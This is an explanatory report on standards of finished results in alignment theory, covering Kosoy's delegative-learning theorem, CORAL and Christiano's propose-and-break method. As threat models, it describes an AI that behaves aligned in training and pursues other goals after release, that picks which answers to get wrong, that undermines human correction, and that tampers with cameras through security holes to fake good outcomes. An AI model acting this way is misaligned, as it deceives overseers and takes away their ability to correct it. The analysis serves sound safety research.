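# What counts as a finished result in AI alignment theory: proof, worst-case argument, estimate or clearer concepts

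## What a result in alignment theory has to show

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers intend, and keep doing so when nobody can check. Most alignment researchers run experiments in which they train a model, test it, and change the training when it misbehaves. Alignment theorists, a smaller group, look for general reasons why a training method should or should not produce a safe system. They draw on mathematics, theoretical computer science, game theory and philosophy, and they disagree about when a piece of their work is done. In this report, a *finished result* is a piece of theoretical work that its community accepts as settled enough to build on. The standard for acceptance depends on the purpose of alignment theory and on why theorists think experiments are not enough.

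### Why experiments are not enough

The systems that most worry alignment theorists do not exist yet. Developers can test today's models, but those tests do not cover their successors, and a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) might do irreparable damage before anyone learned much from testing it. Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Murfet and colleagues gave this as their reason for starting Sequent, a theory-led research organisation since renamed Resolution, in June 2026. In their launch post, they argued that AI companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to give anyone confidence, before a superintelligence is trained, that the training will go well. They want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in situations developers control, such as training and evaluation, will carry over to situations they do not control, such as long tasks at large scale in the world.

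More testing of the same sort does not supply such reasons, as a simple example shows. The functions x and x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) agree at 0, 1 and 2, but at 10 the first gives 10 and the second gives 730. *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that training data likewise determine a model's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs, and that infinitely many functions fit the data but differ elsewhere. Which function a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its architecture, its training algorithm and the order of its data. In the bad case, the model behaves like an aligned one during training and pursues other goals after release. No test of behaviour under training conditions can distinguish it from an aligned model.

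### The vocabulary

A *theorem* is a statement with a proof. For instance, if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. A *conjecture* is a statement proposed as true without a proof. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A *conditional result* is a proof that relies on an unproved assumption. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture holds, then every odd number above five is the sum of three primes, because subtracting 3 leaves an even number above two, which is the sum of two primes.

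A *heuristic argument* gives good grounds for a claim without proving it. For example, there are 250,000 ways to write one million as the sum of two odd numbers. About one in six odd numbers below a million is prime, so several thousand of those sums should consist of two primes, and it would be very surprising if none did.

A *formal model* is a set of mathematical definitions and assumptions that stands in for a real system. For example, a theorist might treat an AI system as a program that picks one action at a time from a fixed list and receives a number as its reward. *Average case* and *worst case* are two ways to measure how such a system fails. A program that errs on one question in ten thousand does very well on average, but its worst case is disastrous if that question is whether to open the gates of a dam.

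That last distinction matters more in alignment than in most engineering. Suppose the program answers a million questions and gets about a hundred wrong. Standard learning theory treats those errors as randomly scattered. The alignment team at UK AISI warns in its 2025 research agenda that a sufficiently advanced AI could choose which questions to get wrong.

### Two fields

Agent foundations is research that seeks a general mathematical account of what agents are and how they reason, where an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. The Shallow Review, a survey of technical AI safety, lists under *Theory* some of the concepts researchers want to make exact, including agency, optimisation strength and abstraction. Altair (2025), who works in the field, describes it in *Agent Foundations* as not quite mathematics and not quite science. He studies something in the real world,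 but almost exclusively by mathematical means, and he is still looking for the right mathematical objects. He runs no experiments because, he wrote, powerful agents do not exist, building one to see what happens would be reckless, and the models of August 2025 did not show the phenomenon he cares about. He cites Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation as a precedent because, as far as he can see, it did not depend on experiments. A commenter on the post objects that humans and present-day models are both agents of a sort, and that a theory that explains neither has given no reason to trust it about anything stronger. The commenter adds that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition. The objection seems right to criticise ignoring the available evidence, and coding agents have improved a good deal since Altair wrote. But the field still needs an argument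 that goes beyond that evidence.

Learning theory, a long-established academic field, studies when a program improves from data, how fast, and how far short of the ideal it stays. A typical result is a *regret bound*, a proved limit on how much worse a learner does than the best policy it could have followed. In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy tries to build a theory of agents from this mathematics. Other researchers want an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that a training method will reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time, data and other resources. According to Sequent, such guarantees exist for some algorithms that learn by trial and reward, but not for any class of learner powerful enough to matter, including neural networks. Its founders plan to prove guarantees under assumptions about training and then make real training match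 those assumptions as closely as they can, rather than prove a guarantee for neural networks.

### Two questions for any result

That plan raises the two questions that apply to every result in the field. Does the conclusion follow from the assumptions, and are the assumptions true of the real system?

A proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its assumptions. For example, we can prove that if Goldbach's conjecture is true, every odd number above five is the sum of three primes, but this doesn't show whether the conjecture is true. If a proof is written so that a program such as Lean can check every step, the inference is about as certain as anything can be, but the assumptions may still be false. Sequent's founders acknowledge that their theories will be toy versions of reality, so an experiment could always add to the confidence that even a formal proof provides.

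A proof about debate, a proposed training method, would cover only part of the case for trusting it. In debate, AI systems play an argumentative game whose winning strategy, if the designers have the rules right, is to give honest and accurate answers. UK AISI lists four claims a developer would have to defend before trusting the outcome: training has taught the systems to play well, good play favours correct answers, the systems' behaviour stays similar after release, and being right most of the time is safe enough. A theorem about the game's rules addresses the second claim, but it needs an assumption about the human judges, who may be wrong in systematic ways. The other claims call for other theory, measurement, or a judgement about how much error a given use can tolerate.

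Physics also has this gap between equations and the things they describe, but AI differs in one respect. A planet is separate from the equations for its orbit, while a neural network is itself mathematics and code, as Nguyen observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. A theorem could therefore, in principle, be about the actual system in use. In practice, the networks have up to trillions of parameters and learn from messy data, and theorists prove things about simpler models. Better mathematics might narrow that part of the gap, but it would not help with the people who supervise the network or the world it acts in, since neither is written in code.

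In 1994 the applied mathematician James Glimm demanded both kinds of validity of science in general. He wrote that a conclusion is correct only if the hypotheses and the reasoning from them are both valid. He was responding to a debate among mathematicians about the value of unproved work, and much of that debate has carried over to alignment theory.

### The quarrel of 1993

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn wrote *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993) in response to physicists, especially Edward Witten, who were finding striking mathematics through physical intuition, without proofs. Some mathematicians had begun to do the same. Jaffe and Quinn welcomed the speculation but worried about its effect on the mathematical literature. They divided mathematical work into two stages, guessing and proving, and compared proof to experiment in physics because both can correct speculation. They proposed that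 an author without a complete proof write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof", ideally put a word like "speculative" in the title, and leave a major share of the credit to whoever supplies the proof.

The argument rests mainly on the rule that mathematicians do not give credit twice for the same result. When somebody eminent claims a theorem on the strength of a sketch, whoever fills in the details gets little credit, so the details stay missing and others cannot safely build on the claim. In a case from Jaffe's own work, Dobrushin and Minlos announced a result in 1973 about phase transitions in quantum field theory that he was also trying to establish. Two years later, when no proof had appeared, Glimm, Jaffe and Spencer went back to the problem, and they eventually proved the result in two ways. A couple of years after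 that, Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement.

The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, which had published the paper, invited replies. Michael Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, agreed with much of the detail, especially the need to distinguish proof from heuristics, but found the general tone too authoritarian. He thought new subjects need a buccaneering phase. As a counterexample to the rule about credit, he cited Hodge, whose proof of his theory of harmonic forms was faulty. Better analysts repaired it, but Hodge kept the credit because his idea mattered more than the repair. The historian Jeremy Gray raised what looks like the harder problem for labels. A mathematician who honestly but wrongly believes a proof is complete will label it a proof, and the referee may agree.

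William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) replied to Jaffe and Quinn, who had cited his theorem on the geometry of certain three-dimensional spaces as a grand insight that had become a roadblock to others. They said he had never fully published the proof. Thurston argued that anyone who asks how mathematicians prove theorems is assuming that theorems are what they produce. He preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which relied on a huge computer calculation, had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. People wanted to understand why it was true, and the calculation did not help them.

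Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in the conventional style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field and advising students to keep out. Thurston thought interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to learn from and newcomers saw little credit left to win. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he mailed notes to about 1,200 people, concentrated on explaining how he thought, and was slow to publish proofs. That subject flourished, and other mathematicians found proofs of their own. Two episodes from one man's memory are limited evidence, but they are a problem for Jaffe and Quinn's argument because proved and published theorems drove people out of foliations.

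Thurston said he did not want weaker standards of proof. He claimed that reliability comes mostly from people thinking critically about ideas, with documents in a supporting role. His example was Andrew Wiles's new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed because of its high-level ideas long before they could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"* that, as of December 1993, the details were still inconclusive and therefore so was the result. Wiles and Richard Taylor closed the gap the following year, which showed that the experts had been right about the ideas, although Jaffe and Quinn were correct that nobody had a proof in 1993.

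### Proof when machines supply it

The discussion has since moved on to machines. Early in 2026 a company called Math Inc. used its AI agent Gauss to complete a machine-checked version of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions, for which a mostly junior team had spent almost two years laying the groundwork. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an American institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, told the story in March. The formal proof on its own, wrote Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, is "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted the theorem. The team had wanted to understand the argument better and to build libraries that later work could use. (In a field where people do doubt the theorems, the check itself would be worth more.)

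What they wanted is hard to define, and Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, proposes to treat it as a set of abilities: someone understands a proof who could have found it, and could find others like it. He illustrates the difference with the theorem about sums of two squares. One proof is a line of school algebra:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

The product of two sums of two squares is itself a sum of two squares. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². One proof uses the identity (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)², which anyone can check by multiplying out, but which doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Another proof uses complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, and defines the norm of such a number as a² + b². The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, so a product of two sums of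 two squares is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares. Both proofs establish the same fact, but a reader of the second also learns a method and ideas that remain fundamental to number theory.

By August, AI systems had solved longstanding open problems. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) remarked that mathematicians everywhere were turning into philosophers, forced to work out what they value. He objects to reducing mathematics to the theorems a machine can produce, and wants mathematicians to keep building concepts and finding new uses for the tools. In alignment theory, as proofs become easier to produce, it becomes easier to learn whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to find out whether the assumptions hold and choose definitions worth proving things about, which Sequent suggests may be the hardest part of mathematics.

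Alignment theorists use four standards for a finished result. Under the theorem standard, which Kosoy's programme exemplifies, a result is finished when someone has stated and proved it in a formal model. Under the worst-case standard, which is Paul Christiano's method, a proposal is finished when nobody can tell a concrete, plausible story in which it produces a dangerously misaligned AI. Under the standard of the physics-style estimate, a calculation is finished when it agrees with measurement well enough for people to trust it, even if it rests on unproved approximations. Under the standard of deconfusion, a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, work is finished when people can think about a topic without talking nonsense, even if the work contains no mathematics.

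## The case for requiring theorems

Vanessa Kosoy earned a mathematics degree and spent years writing computer-vision software before MIRI began paying her to research alignment. Her case for theorems starts from her dissatisfaction with how people argue about AI without them.

### Arguing without mathematics

In an interview, Kosoy said that debates about whether a design is safe end in hand-waving philosophical arguments with no solid basis. Will Petillo made a similar point in his introduction to the interview. Anyone can discuss questions such as whether seeking power is a natural consequence of wanting things or an accident of human evolution, he observed, but the terms are so loose that disagreements become a clash of intuitions.

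Kosoy found the orthogonality thesis convincing once she saw how to state it mathematically. The thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular, is that any level of intelligence can go with any set of values. In the mathematical version, values become a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent becomes a procedure that picks the actions with the highest expected number. Nothing in these definitions restricts which function a capable agent maximises. They establish that a brilliant agent with terrible values is possible, but not how likely any particular training method is to produce one.

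With a full theory of agents, researchers could build formal models in which they prove that a design is or isn't aligned. If they couldn't find a proof, they could rely on a well-supported conjecture, as cryptographers do when they base a protocol's security on an unproved assumption that has strong evidence behind it. Kosoy grants that a proof wouldn't give certainty, but it would replace a long chain of informal steps, any of which might be wrong or hide an assumption, with an explicit list of assumptions that people could check. She compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone whose password is their birthday. Checking the assumptions about an AI system might require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

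Petillo asked Kosoy whether researchers could instead study the systems people actually use, look for patterns, and revise the theory when new data contradict it. Like Sequent's founders, Kosoy doubts that such patterns will carry over to new kinds of system. She makes a comparison with climate science. Physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so climate scientists can forecast conditions that nobody has yet recorded. Without the physics they would have only a correlation, and people could keep arguing about whether something else caused the warming. Kosoy thinks AI researchers have only correlations now. She wants both experiments and theory, but thinks theory has fallen behind. She also accepts that a good theory might show there is nothing to worry about.

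### From an ideal agent to a real one

Kosoy uses "agent" to mean a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of its world, and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants to turn that description into a formal definition and work out what follows from it. She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs never halt and no general method can identify which ones.

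Much of the learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to supply what AIXI lacks. A real agent has limited computing power. It operates in a world too complicated for it to describe exactly, partly because that world contains other agents, who may be trying to predict the agent's actions. It may care about things it can't observe directly, such as how many people have malaria. And it operates in one particular world, so a proof that it does well on average over many imaginary worlds gives little assurance that it will do well in the real one. Kosoy therefore wants a regret bound that holds in whichever world turns out to be real. No such bound exists for an agent that can make a permanent mistake, unless the agent has some help.

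### The two-button machine

A learner has a machine with two buttons and must press one of them in every round. One button earns a point, and the other breaks the machine, which then earns nothing for the rest of the game. The buttons look identical, and each is equally likely to be the bad one.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds. Whatever rule the learner follows, its first press breaks the machine half the time, so on average it earns 500 of a possible 1,000 points. A longer game doesn't help, since over a million rounds the learner loses half a million points on average. It can't learn from its first mistake, because that mistake ends the game.

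Now suppose the learner can ask an adviser to press a button on its behalf. The adviser knows the machine and never breaks it, so the learner can find the safe button with one request and press it from then on. It earns all 1,000 points, or 999 if asking for help deducts a point, and it would lose at most one point even over a million rounds.

The button that breaks the machine leads to a *trap*, a state from which the learner can never recover its losses. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) used a version of this example to show that no algorithm can learn to act well in every environment that may contain traps. Theorists had mostly avoided the difficulty. Some assumed that the environment has no traps. Others divided time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or scored the learner without counting earlier disasters against it. The resulting algorithms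 explore at random, and for general classes of environments they eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is acceptable in a video game but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot, unless the designers have a simulation good enough to train it in.

The two-button machine makes the adviser's job look too easy, because any safe adviser there is also a perfect one. Suppose instead that the machine has three buttons. One breaks the machine, one earns half a point, and one earns a full point. The adviser never presses the first, but it presses the half-point button nine times in ten and the full-point button otherwise. A learner that always defers to this adviser stays safe but averages 0.55 points a round forever. To do better, it has to find the best button without trying the one that breaks the machine.

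### The theorem

Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state it has a probability greater than some number ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. The adviser can therefore be quite mediocre. The learner starts with a list of N hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds to actions and how the adviser behaves.

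1. It divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it currently thinks each one is, and adopts the best plan for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action in the plan, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it acts. If under any of them the adviser would never take that action, it asks the adviser to act instead.
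3. It updates its probabilities after seeing what happened and, if it asked for help, what the adviser did.
4. It strikes off any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a small threshold. If that removes the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions it knows to be safe until the interval ends, and asks for help when it knows of none.

The check in step 2 keeps the learner out of traps. The true hypothesis is normally still on the list, so any action that passes the check is one the real adviser might take, and the real adviser never enters a trap. The learner can therefore avoid dangerous actions without knowing why they are dangerous.

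The learner also asks for help less and less. It asks only when its hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, so each answer gives it some information about which hypothesis is true. Picking out one hypothesis from N takes a limited amount of information (ln N nats), and each request supplies at least a certain minimum, so the learner must eventually stop asking. A similar argument limits how much reward the learner loses by following a wrong hypothesis. Either its plan earns less than the best plan would, in which case the rewards are evidence against the hypothesis, or the plan is good enough anyway.

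The theorem turns this into numbers. Let h be the horizon, roughly the number of rounds that matter. (Formally, Kosoy gives a reward n rounds ahead the weight γⁿ, and h is 1/(1 − γ).) Measure regret on a scale where 1 means earning the maximum reward in every round. Then, once h is large enough, whichever hypothesis is true,

regret < C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1) / h]^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions, t measures how costly a non-fatal mistake can be, and C is a fixed constant. The important part is the h in the denominator. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the share of value lost falls to a tenth. The bound on the total loss still grows, but only a thousandfold, and the number of requests for help grows about tenfold. Without the adviser, as the two-button machine shows, the share lost can stay at a half however long the game goes on.

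The learner can still enter a trap under the theorem, because it discards improbable hypotheses and one of them might be true. The proof limits the chance of this mistake, and that chance shrinks as the horizon grows but is never zero.

### What the proof settles

The proof establishes that a cautious adviser who is only occasionally right can be enough to make learning possible where a single mistake is permanent. That was not obvious beforehand. As far as Kosoy knew, nobody had proved a regret bound for a learner that asks for help in this way. The assumptions carry everything else:

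- The true environment and the adviser's true behaviour are on the learner's initial list, and the list is finite.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the learner can always see which state it is in.
- The adviser never makes an irreversible mistake in any state, including states that only the learner would have brought about.
- The learner knows how much reward each state earns, and the reward measures what people actually want.
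- The designer knows the horizon in advance, because the threshold and the length of the intervals depend on it.

Some of these are simplifications that later mathematics might remove. Kosoy expected, for example, that someone could derive a bound in terms of the number of states and actions instead of the number of hypotheses, N. That would be an improvement, because the existing bound weakens quickly as N grows. With a million hypotheses, the N⁶ inside the fourth root multiplies the bound by a billion. If C is about 1, the horizon would have to exceed 10³⁶ rounds before the theorem guaranteed anything, so the theorem is best read as a proof that the problem has a solution rather than as a specification for a machine.

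The assumption about reward matters most for alignment, and neither more data nor a better bound would remove it. In this model, a trap is a state that ruins the learner's long-run reward. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* points out that a superintelligent system would not regard damaging people's means of correcting it as a trap, although it would be one for the people. A learner with the wrong reward could satisfy Kosoy's theorem and still damage those means of correction. Its adviser would have to share the wrong reward, because the theorem requires an adviser that is safe by the learner's own measure. Whether assumptions like these fit any deployed system is a separate question.

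### The programme since 2023

Kosoy has since concentrated on the first assumption in the list, that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. This assumption fails in a world that contains other agents and far more detail than any computer can hold. To address this, she developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can leave some things unspecified. Suppose that every second toss of a coin comes up heads, and the tosses in between follow a rule too complicated for the learner to represent. An ordinary hypothesis has to assign a probability to every toss and will get the complicated ones wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can consist of just the rule that every second toss comes up heads. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the learner looks for a plan that does well even under the least favourable distribution in the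 set.

Since 2023 Kosoy has posted a master's thesis that proves regret bounds for learners of this kind in a simple setting, where the learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. She regards the thesis partly as evidence that infra-Bayesianism is viable. A later paper, whose first author is her colleague Alex Appel (who writes as Diffractor), extends regret bounds to a much broader class of decisions. Another paper is about learners that may give several answers at once and are counted as correct if at least one answer is right and none is predictably wrong. There are also recorded lectures for newcomers and a course on the underlying learning theory.

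Kosoy and Appel make up the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's application for money to hire a third researcher, lists three main areas of current work. The first is how learners can exploit the fact that the world is made of parts, which might explain why neural networks generalise as well as they do. The second is agents that reason about their own thinking, where Kosoy hopes to find a better treatment of traps. The third is groups of agents that learn about each other. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, from sources that included the British research agency ARIA and several charitable funds, but this application raised no money.

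That outcome seems at odds with Kosoy's view of what holds the agenda back. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme does little to speed it up. Kosoy replied that her programme has many problems people could work on in parallel, and she still maintains that there are more of these problems than competent researchers to work on them. If she is right, requiring theorems has a considerable advantage. A newcomer can try to prove a published regret bound without one of its assumptions, and can tell when they have succeeded, even if they don't share Kosoy's intuitions about AI. AI systems that prove theorems could also do some of this work, such as improving the dependence on N, where it is fairly clear what statement to prove.

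### When CORAL would build

Kosoy also has a proposal for an aligned AI. She described an earlier version to Petillo, called it Physicalist Superimitation, and said the approach was semi-formal. The AI would treat a human being as a computation that the universe is running. It would work out which computations are running, which of those are agents, and which agent is its user, and then infer the user's values from their thoughts as well as their behaviour. COSI, short for computational superimitation, appears to be a later form of the same idea.

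*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* is sceptical. It argues that every attempt so far to write down the desired relationship between a person and a machine has been wrong somewhere, and that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them. It expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel will not decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied on behalf of herself and CORAL, adding that Appel might have his own view. She does hope to build a superintelligence based on COSI or some descendant of it, when four things are true:

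1. The theory is much more developed than it is now.
2. CORAL has tested the assumptions extensively in theory. It has reduced them as far as possible to a simple and intuitive core, studied their consequences to see whether they form a coherent and convincing picture, and connected them to knowledge in fields such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
3. CORAL has tested the assumptions extensively in practice, by building scaled-down models and examining them with interpretability tools (tools for reading what goes on inside an AI system) that come out of the same theory.
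4. Waiting for even stronger evidence is no longer feasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

Theorems would help meet the first condition and parts of the second, but people would still have to judge whether the assumptions are simple, intuitive and convincing. The third condition calls for experiments, and the fourth depends on what CORAL's rivals do. For Kosoy, then, a proof finishes a piece of mathematics but not a design, which is finished only when people have good reason to believe the proof's assumptions.

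Her reply only partly answers the worry about acting alone. She welcomes criticism from other researchers and would support a global moratorium that also bound CORAL. Without a moratorium, she will not promise to wait for an academic consensus that she thinks would never arrive. None of the first three conditions has a threshold, so CORAL would decide for itself whether it had met them.

### Working on what one can prove

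A theorist who has to produce theorems may drift towards questions with provable answers, whether or not those questions matter for safety. For example, Kosoy's programme is not mainly about neural networks, although the systems people worry about run on them.

Kosoy begins her reply by noting that nobody has a good mathematical theory of deep learning, the family of methods for training large neural networks. As she explained to Petillo, theorists have results for networks with two or three layers, or under other simplifying assumptions. They can also prove that the learning problem is intractable for arbitrary data, even when the network could represent the right answer perfectly. Since networks learn many different things in practice, real data must have some special structure that makes this possible, but nobody can yet describe that structure mathematically. Kosoy suspects it is related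 to how the world divides into parts and scales, which is one reason CORAL studies this.

She would want a more general theory even if somebody fully explained deep learning, because today's algorithms may not be the ones that produce dangerous AI, and because what it means for a system to be aligned should not depend on its architecture. She also wants the theory to cover human beings, since an AI that learns human values needs some account of what a human agent is. She sees three ways for the general theory to become useful: theorists might combine it with a future theory of deep learning, engineers might use it to design new algorithms, or engineers might build systems by analogy with simpler ones that theorists understand. Deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of actions, is an existing example of such an analogy. Its simpler counterpart, plain Q-learning,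 has a mathematical theory.

This case rests on an argument that every basic question about agency is relevant to safety. If an AI lacks some aspect of intelligence that nobody understands, it is probably too weak to protect people from other, dangerous AIs. If it has that aspect, nobody knows why or how, and the AI is probably unaligned, because only a small share of possible AIs are aligned and an unexplained influence will probably produce one that isn't.

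This explains why Kosoy asks the questions she does better than it explains which of them get answers. The regret bounds that she and Appel have published since 2023 concern prediction and fairly simple kinds of decision, while the proposal for an aligned AI was still semi-formal when she described it to Petillo. We would expect that pattern if the objection were right, but also if they were solving easy cases first, as researchers ordinarily do. Later theorems would count in Kosoy's favour if they began to cover the steps that COSI depends on, such as identifying the user. The argument about unexplained aspects of intelligence is also weaker than it looks, because its second half relies on the informal claim that alignment is a small target. People who think that training on human data makes the target much larger will not accept that claim, and neither side has yet proved a theorem to support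 its view.

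## The case for informal worst-case argument

Kosoy turned to mathematics because informal arguments about AI never seemed to settle anything. Paul Christiano, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), keeps the arguments informal but gives them rules. Each argument concerns one training algorithm, and anyone who thinks it is unsafe has to describe a specific way it could go wrong.

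### Propose and break

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for preventing this depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn, how they generalise, and how this changes as they grow. Christiano wants an algorithm that works whatever those facts turn out to be. It must also be competitive, meaning roughly as cheap and capable as the unsafe algorithm it would replace, because otherwise somebody would use the unsafe one.

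The method is a loop:

1. Propose an algorithm.
2. Look for a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI or turns out to be uncompetitive.
3. If there is such a story, repair or replace the algorithm and return to step 2.
4. If there isn't, describe the algorithm in more detail, which makes failure stories easier to find, and look again.

A single story about how an algorithm could fail is enough to rule it out, even if the events in the story are unlikely. This makes the work fast, because thinking of one such story is often easier than predicting how the algorithm will behave in practice. The story can also be set in a very simple imaginary world, because an algorithm that works in the worst case has to work there too.

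A commenter on the post put the goal into logical form. There exists a method m such that, for all plausible worlds w, m is safe in w:

∃m ∀w: Safe(m, w)

Software that writes other software uses a similar loop. Suppose we want a program that returns the larger of two numbers. The first attempt always returns the first number, and it fails on the pair (1, 2). The second attempt always returns the second number, which works on (1, 2) but fails on (2, 1). The third returns the first number if it is bigger and the second otherwise. It works on both earlier pairs, and no other pair breaks it. At each step we looked either for a pair that breaks one program or for a program that works on a short list of pairs, so we never had to compare every program with every pair.

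With programs this simple, we can prove that no failing pair remains. Nobody can search all plausible worlds this way, so Christiano accepts an algorithm when people can't think of a way it would fail. That is a weaker condition than the algorithm having no failures. When a commenter pointed this out, he replied that the difference won't matter until somebody has an algorithm that meets the weaker condition. At that point, people should look for a reason why no failure story is possible.

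### Three algorithms and the stories that break them

Christiano's first example is an AI that has cameras and motors and learns from human feedback. Its developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted videos would get high ratings.

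In the failure story, the first model comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some of the plans it can evaluate involve gaining influence in ways the raters can't follow, then using that influence to tamper with the cameras. The faked footage looks better than any real future would, so the AI chooses one of those plans. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. He filled in details to check that the story was plausible. For instance, the AI might open a security hole by changing some configuration files, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The story didn't contradict anything he knew about the world, so he looked for another algorithm.

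An obvious repair is to have AI assistants help the raters judge a plan, perhaps by pointing out consequences they had missed. *Iterated amplification* and related methods such as debate take this approach. Developers keep the assistants safe by training them only on tasks that break down into smaller and smaller pieces, until a person can check each piece directly.

In the second story, the AI's knowledge doesn't break down like that. The AI learned its model of the world from a huge amount of video by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to fit the data. The model makes valuable predictions about events that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. But training it took far more computation than an assistant can use to answer a question, and produced too many intermediate results for an assistant to memorise. The assistants therefore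 can't tell whether a plan involves off-screen computers that will tamper with the cameras. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors, and those who use it face the same problem as in the first story.

*Imitative generalisation*, the third algorithm, is meant to give people the knowledge itself. Developers search for a model that people can understand (with help if necessary), find plausible, and use to make the predictions themselves, rather than accepting any model that predicts the videos. People could then use it to work out whether a plan involves tampering.

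But suppose the best model describes the world atom by atom and includes a shortcut for computing the video directly from the atoms. People need all the atomic facts to predict the video, but they don't need to know which atoms make up a person. Adding that information would make the model more complicated, and so less probable by the standards of the search, without improving its predictions. The search therefore leaves it out, and people can't use the resulting model to find out whether anyone is alive, even though it predicts every pixel.

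Christiano then found a mistake in his own story. No computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself, so the AI would have to describe at least some things more roughly. But the rougher description could still use concepts alien to people, and then the same problem returns. He concluded that the amended story could probably happen, and that imitative generalisation needed to change.

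Christiano included this example partly to show how broadly he interprets "plausible". A story can be very strange, as long as it doesn't contradict a clear assumption about reality. If it does, he states the assumption and uses it to rule out other stories too. These assumptions play the same role as the hypotheses of Kosoy's theorem, although Christiano adds them only when he needs them to rule out a story.

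### When to stop

Christiano counts two kinds of result as success. One is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story. He would then build and test it. The other is a general argument that no algorithm can work. If every proposal seems to fail, he tries to combine the individual failure stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible. That account might also identify extra facts about the world that any solution would have to rely on.

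A commenter called Ofer suggested a candidate for the general argument. Many proposals use helper models to train or check other models. If any helper capable enough to be useful is also capable enough to be dangerous, and people couldn't detect the danger without another helper, then at some point developers would have to train a helper they couldn't check. The argument would defeat this whole family of proposals, but it assumes that no model is both useful and easy to check, which would need a separate argument.

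In 2021 Christiano thought there was a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm that looks as if it works, but he wrote, "I don't expect to literally have a proof-of-safety". At best, he expected some convincing arguments and several years of people trying and failing to find a plausible story of how the algorithm could fail. Experiments might still reveal failures nobody had anticipated, and he expected the practical work to take orders of magnitude more investment than the theory. For Christiano, then, a proposal is finished when it is ready to build and test.

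Christiano said that his optimism came largely from a "soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that theorists in mathematics and computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't. Another was that a failure as extreme as egregious misalignment ought to be avoidable. A critic objected that egregious misalignment is the default, and that avoiding it is an unsolved research problem because nobody can yet show concretely what the code to prevent it would look like. Christiano agreed that it is in some sense the default, but compared it to a computer that records your keystrokes and sends them to a stranger when you open a compressed file. You would think that better code could have prevented this, whatever the facts about compression. The analogy doesn't fully answer the objection, since we are confident that a safe program for opening files is possible mainly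 because people have written some.

### Stories before definitions

To a mathematician, the method's most obvious weakness is that "plausible story" has no definition. Christiano acknowledged that this would make it much harder to interest traditional theorists. He cites the early history of modern cryptography as a precedent. By his account, researchers then told stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret. The stories led only gradually to exact definitions such as *semantic security*.

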